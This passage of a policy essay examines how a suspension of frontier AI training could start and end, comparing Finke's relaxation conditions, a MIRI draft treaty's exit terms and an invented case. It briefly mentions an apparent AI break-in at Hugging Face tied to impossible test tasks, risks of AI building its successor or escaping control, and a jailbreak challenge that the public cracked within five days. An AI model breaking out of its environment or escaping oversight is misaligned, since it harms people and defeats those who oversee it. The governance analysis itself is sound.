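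The length of each suspension depended largely on what was missing. Airspace reopened quickly because regulators needed only a number. The Fable 5 order ended in under three weeks because Anthropic needed only a better classifier. The virus researchers waited three years for a way to weigh benefits against risks, a question on which experts disagreed. A suspension of AI training would probably resemble the virus case, because developing a reliable test of what a new model can do is a research problem, and people also disagree about how much risk to accept.

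### What should start a suspension

*When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, raised the question of what should trigger a pause. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, describes the report as a call for a worldwide pause in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. He points out that Anthropic acknowledges a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but leaves all three open. He argues that a pause without conditions for resuming only defers the problem.

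A suspension should start before an AI system can design and build its successor without people, the development Anthropic fears, because the system's owner could already use it to find better training methods. A government could choose an earlier trigger, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research. But METR's estimate of that speedup at Anthropic was too imprecise to show whether the company had passed a threshold of, say, 2.5 times.

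An incident is easier to recognise than a capability, and it gives officials the evidence of actual harm that they lacked in 1974. But it may also lead them to the wrong response. The break-in at Hugging Face resulted partly from impossible test tasks and a shared server, which OpenAI could fix without a halt to training elsewhere. A government that reacts to each incident with a broad suspension will often halt training that had nothing to do with the cause. But if it waits for that evidence before acting at all, it does nothing to prevent the first catastrophe.

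Based on the five-premise argument, a suspension could start when two conditions are met. First, independent testers report that they cannot rule out a specified grave harm from the next models. Second, a regulator finds that no narrower control will be ready before companies train those models, and publishes the controls it considered and why it rejected each. The testers' report would be evidence for premise 1, and the regulator's finding would be evidence for premise 3. Together they would also answer the judge's main complaint in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, that officials had not considered any alternatives.

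Someone has to make these findings quickly. A company knows its own models best, but it loses money and may lose its lead if it stops. A legislature has more authority but can take months. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues divides the work between an international technical body and an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour in an approved training run, the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. Its director can also make emergency changes to the compute limits, but these lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

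A country could divide authority the same way domestically, letting a regulator stop training for thirty days but requiring the legislature to approve anything longer. The limit protects developers from an overcautious official, but it also lets a divided legislature end a necessary suspension by doing nothing. Under the treaty, a single government can end one by withholding its agreement, because the Council acts only by consensus.

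The consensus rule causes a similar problem for inspections. Under the draft treaty, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council orders an inspection of a suspected site, the state must give inspectors access within 24 hours. But the Council's decision to inspect must be unanimous, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, sanctions or, as a last resort, the sabotage and military action that the treaty permits.

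### Conditions for relaxing a compute limit

In July 2026 Finke published the most detailed study so far of how an AI agreement should end. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement that caps training compute, with a cap like the one in the MIRI treaty, and that some weaker AI developers are still outside it. He also assumes that signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so a state that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation. He calls any condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, including termination conditions, which end the agreement for good.

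A good condition depends on what the agreement is for. Finke lists several risks that states might want to reduce and several conditions for relaxing the cap, but he doesn't match them. His discussion suggests the following pairs:

- Loss of control over autonomous AI: researchers can explain a capable model's outputs completely, or prove limits on what it will do.
- Catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic: a capable model withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output.
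- Military instability: states publish how they will act once advanced AI exists, or develop it together in one monitored project.
- Unemployment and other social disruption: each state submits a plan for dealing with it.

A state that cares mainly about pandemics could want the cap lifted once the second condition is met, while a state that fears losing control of AI would insist on meeting the first. If they sign without settling this, they postpone the argument until one of them wants to resume training.

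Finke judges seven types of condition by four criteria. He ranks accuracy first, meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it on paper. The second criterion is how much freedom the condition leaves each state. The third is verifiability, or how easily everyone can agree that somebody has met the condition, and the fourth is whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

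| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
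| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The absence of incidents is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. People would still be using existing models during the suspension, so a year without incidents would show that those models were fairly safe, but it would reveal little about the stronger ones that companies would train next. Finke adds that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately.

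Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness, is the only condition with high accuracy, but it is hard to define. The signatories could ask a council of experts whether lifting the cap would raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. But governments might worry more than the experts about unemployment, or be more willing to take risks, and they would be reluctant to let the council decide.

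A narrower question would be easier to answer but could give false reassurance. Finke describes a 2025 study in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected AI system. None found a method that produced harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for resuming training, the signatories would have lifted the cap too early.

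Finke therefore recommends fixing the end date now and the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society, and the signatories would have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

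The plan deals sensibly with what nobody yet knows, but it favors a state that wants to resume training early, which can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories, rather than all of them, could decide. This would prevent a small state from ending the agreement, but the United States and China would certainly be in the group.

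### Raising the limit in steps

Finke envisions raising the cap gradually, with each increase coming after a condition is met. A large enough increase would effectively end the agreement. He doesn't specify the size or timing of the increases, and equal increases in compute would not produce equal increases in ability.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After five years, a run at the original cap can do what would have taken 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute at the start. If officials then raise the cap tenfold, a run at the new cap can do what would have taken 2,430 times the original cap at the start. Most of that increase comes from the five years of better methods. If research restrictions halve the speed of progress, the gain from better methods over five years is about 16-fold, and a run at the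 new cap is equivalent to about 160 times the original cap.

Officials should therefore measure each step by what the resulting models can do. They could first let one or two developers train at the higher limit, under inspection, and keep those models away from customers and from AI research while independent testers examined them. Other developers could train at the same limit if the tests found nothing alarming. Otherwise, officials would need to deal with only one or two models. This would favour the developers who trained first, so officials could choose them by how good their security is, or require them to share their safety results.

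### The exit terms of the MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues chose nearly the opposite terms from Finke's, and their draft makes the halt as hard as possible to end by accident.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Review | A new organisation proposes conditions during the first five years | A conference every three years |
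| Who can relax the limits | The signatories, or an agreed group of them | The United States and China, if both agree |
| Notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 12 months |
| Duties of a departing state | None specified | Remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
| Result if nobody agrees | The agreement ends | The limits stay |

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits: a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. But the treaty's article on duration contains none of these, and Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate. A state that signed would therefore have no legal right to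 resume training when the conditions were met, and would have to persuade both Washington and Beijing.

Both proposals let a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, wording taken from older arms-control treaties. They set different notice periods because they guard against different dangers. Finke fears that a state outside the agreement will suddenly catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he sets the same notice period to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues fear that a signatory will leave in order to build superintelligence. They want twelve months' notice to ensure that it gives up the means to do so, and they would still allow other states to use force against it afterwards.

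Finke's shorter notice makes states more willing to join, but a departing state would keep all its chips and could start a large run as soon as the four months ended. The treaty's duties would prevent that if anyone could enforce them, but a state that leaves because it believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to hand over its most valuable computers first. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention that governments could add stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's large clusters.

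Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that says nothing about ending unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw can also be a ground for leaving, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance of taking the lead might count. States would disagree about that, so it's better to write the terms for leaving into the treaty.

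### Three designs for one case

This invented case applies three designs to the same suspension. A government stops all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because testers cannot tell whether the next models could attack power grids without human help. It would prefer to license runs individually, but that requires a reliable test, and nobody knows when researchers will develop one.

- Fixed end date: the suspension expires after 18 months.
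- Proof of safety: it ends when developers prove that their next models are safe, which takes them six months once the test exists.
- Regular review: a regulator decides every six months whether the test is ready, and exempts runs that are needed to develop it.

| When the test is ready | Fixed end date | Proof of safety | Regular review, if the regulator makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | Ends 8 months late | Ends 6 months late | Ends 2 months late |
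| Month 30 | Ends 12 months early | Ends 6 months late | Ends on time |
| Never | Ends with no control in place | Never ends | The regulator renews it indefinitely or gives up |

A fixed end date is easy to verify and lets businesses plan, but the suspension will end too early if the research takes longer than legislators expected. Developers who expect the suspension to expire can also stockpile chips and prepare their largest training runs for the following day, and everyone with an interest in the result can focus their lobbying on a single decision. If the legislature renews the suspension each time out of habit, it becomes permanent.

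Proof that a specific control works well enough is a more reasonable demand than proof that a model is safe. Requiring proof of safety is more likely to make a suspension endless, because even an excellent test cannot prove that no future model could ever attack a power grid. Officials who notice this will be tempted to accept weaker evidence, such as a certain number of hours without a successful attack. They may then end the suspension too early, as the five-day failure in Finke's example suggests.

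Regular review does best in the table because the last column assumes that the regulator makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that, at each review before the test is ready, political pressure has a 10 per cent chance of leading the regulator to end the suspension. If the test is ready in month 30, the suspension must first survive reviews in months 6, 12, 18 and 24. The chance that it does is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so it ends too early about a third of the time. Annual reviews would reduce the chance of ending too early to 19 per cent, but the regulator would not lift the suspension until month 36.

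A regulator is at least as likely to keep the suspension too long as to end it too early, because officials get more blame for allowing a disaster than for delaying a cure. If the regulator wrongly extends the suspension half the time once the test is ready, the suspension will last an average of six months past the first review that should have ended it, and if the regulator always finds a reason to wait, it will never end.

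Exemptions can undermine a suspension without formally ending it. A company could describe its next commercial model as an experiment needed for the test, and the military could claim that its own runs are too important to stop. If the regulator accepts such claims, only the developers with the least influence remain suspended, but if it rejects every request, it blocks the research needed to end the suspension. The regulator could limit exempt runs to a small share of a company's compute, require the company to publish the safety results, and forbid it to sell the models or use them to improve others. A company that wanted the model rather than the research would then gain little from an exemption.

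The most important term of a suspension may be the one that determines what happens when legislators can't agree. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters of a suspension would have to make their case again. That fits premise 5, because the burden of justification falls on the restriction. But a few determined legislators could then block renewal and end the suspension while the danger was as great as ever. If the suspension instead continues until it is repealed, a few legislators could block repeal in the same way. In either case, the balance of power among politicians decides the outcome.

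As a compromise, a deadlock could raise the limit by one step instead of removing it. In the invented case, the legislature would set an 18-month term. To extend it, the regulator would have to publish a new finding that testers still could not rule out the danger and that no narrower control was ready, and the legislature would have to approve the extension. If the legislature failed to vote, the limit would rise from 10²⁶ to perhaps 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one or two inspected developers, and a new six-month term would begin. Repeated deadlocks would still end the suspension eventually, but after each one, testers would examine a slightly stronger model and report to the legislature before it voted again.
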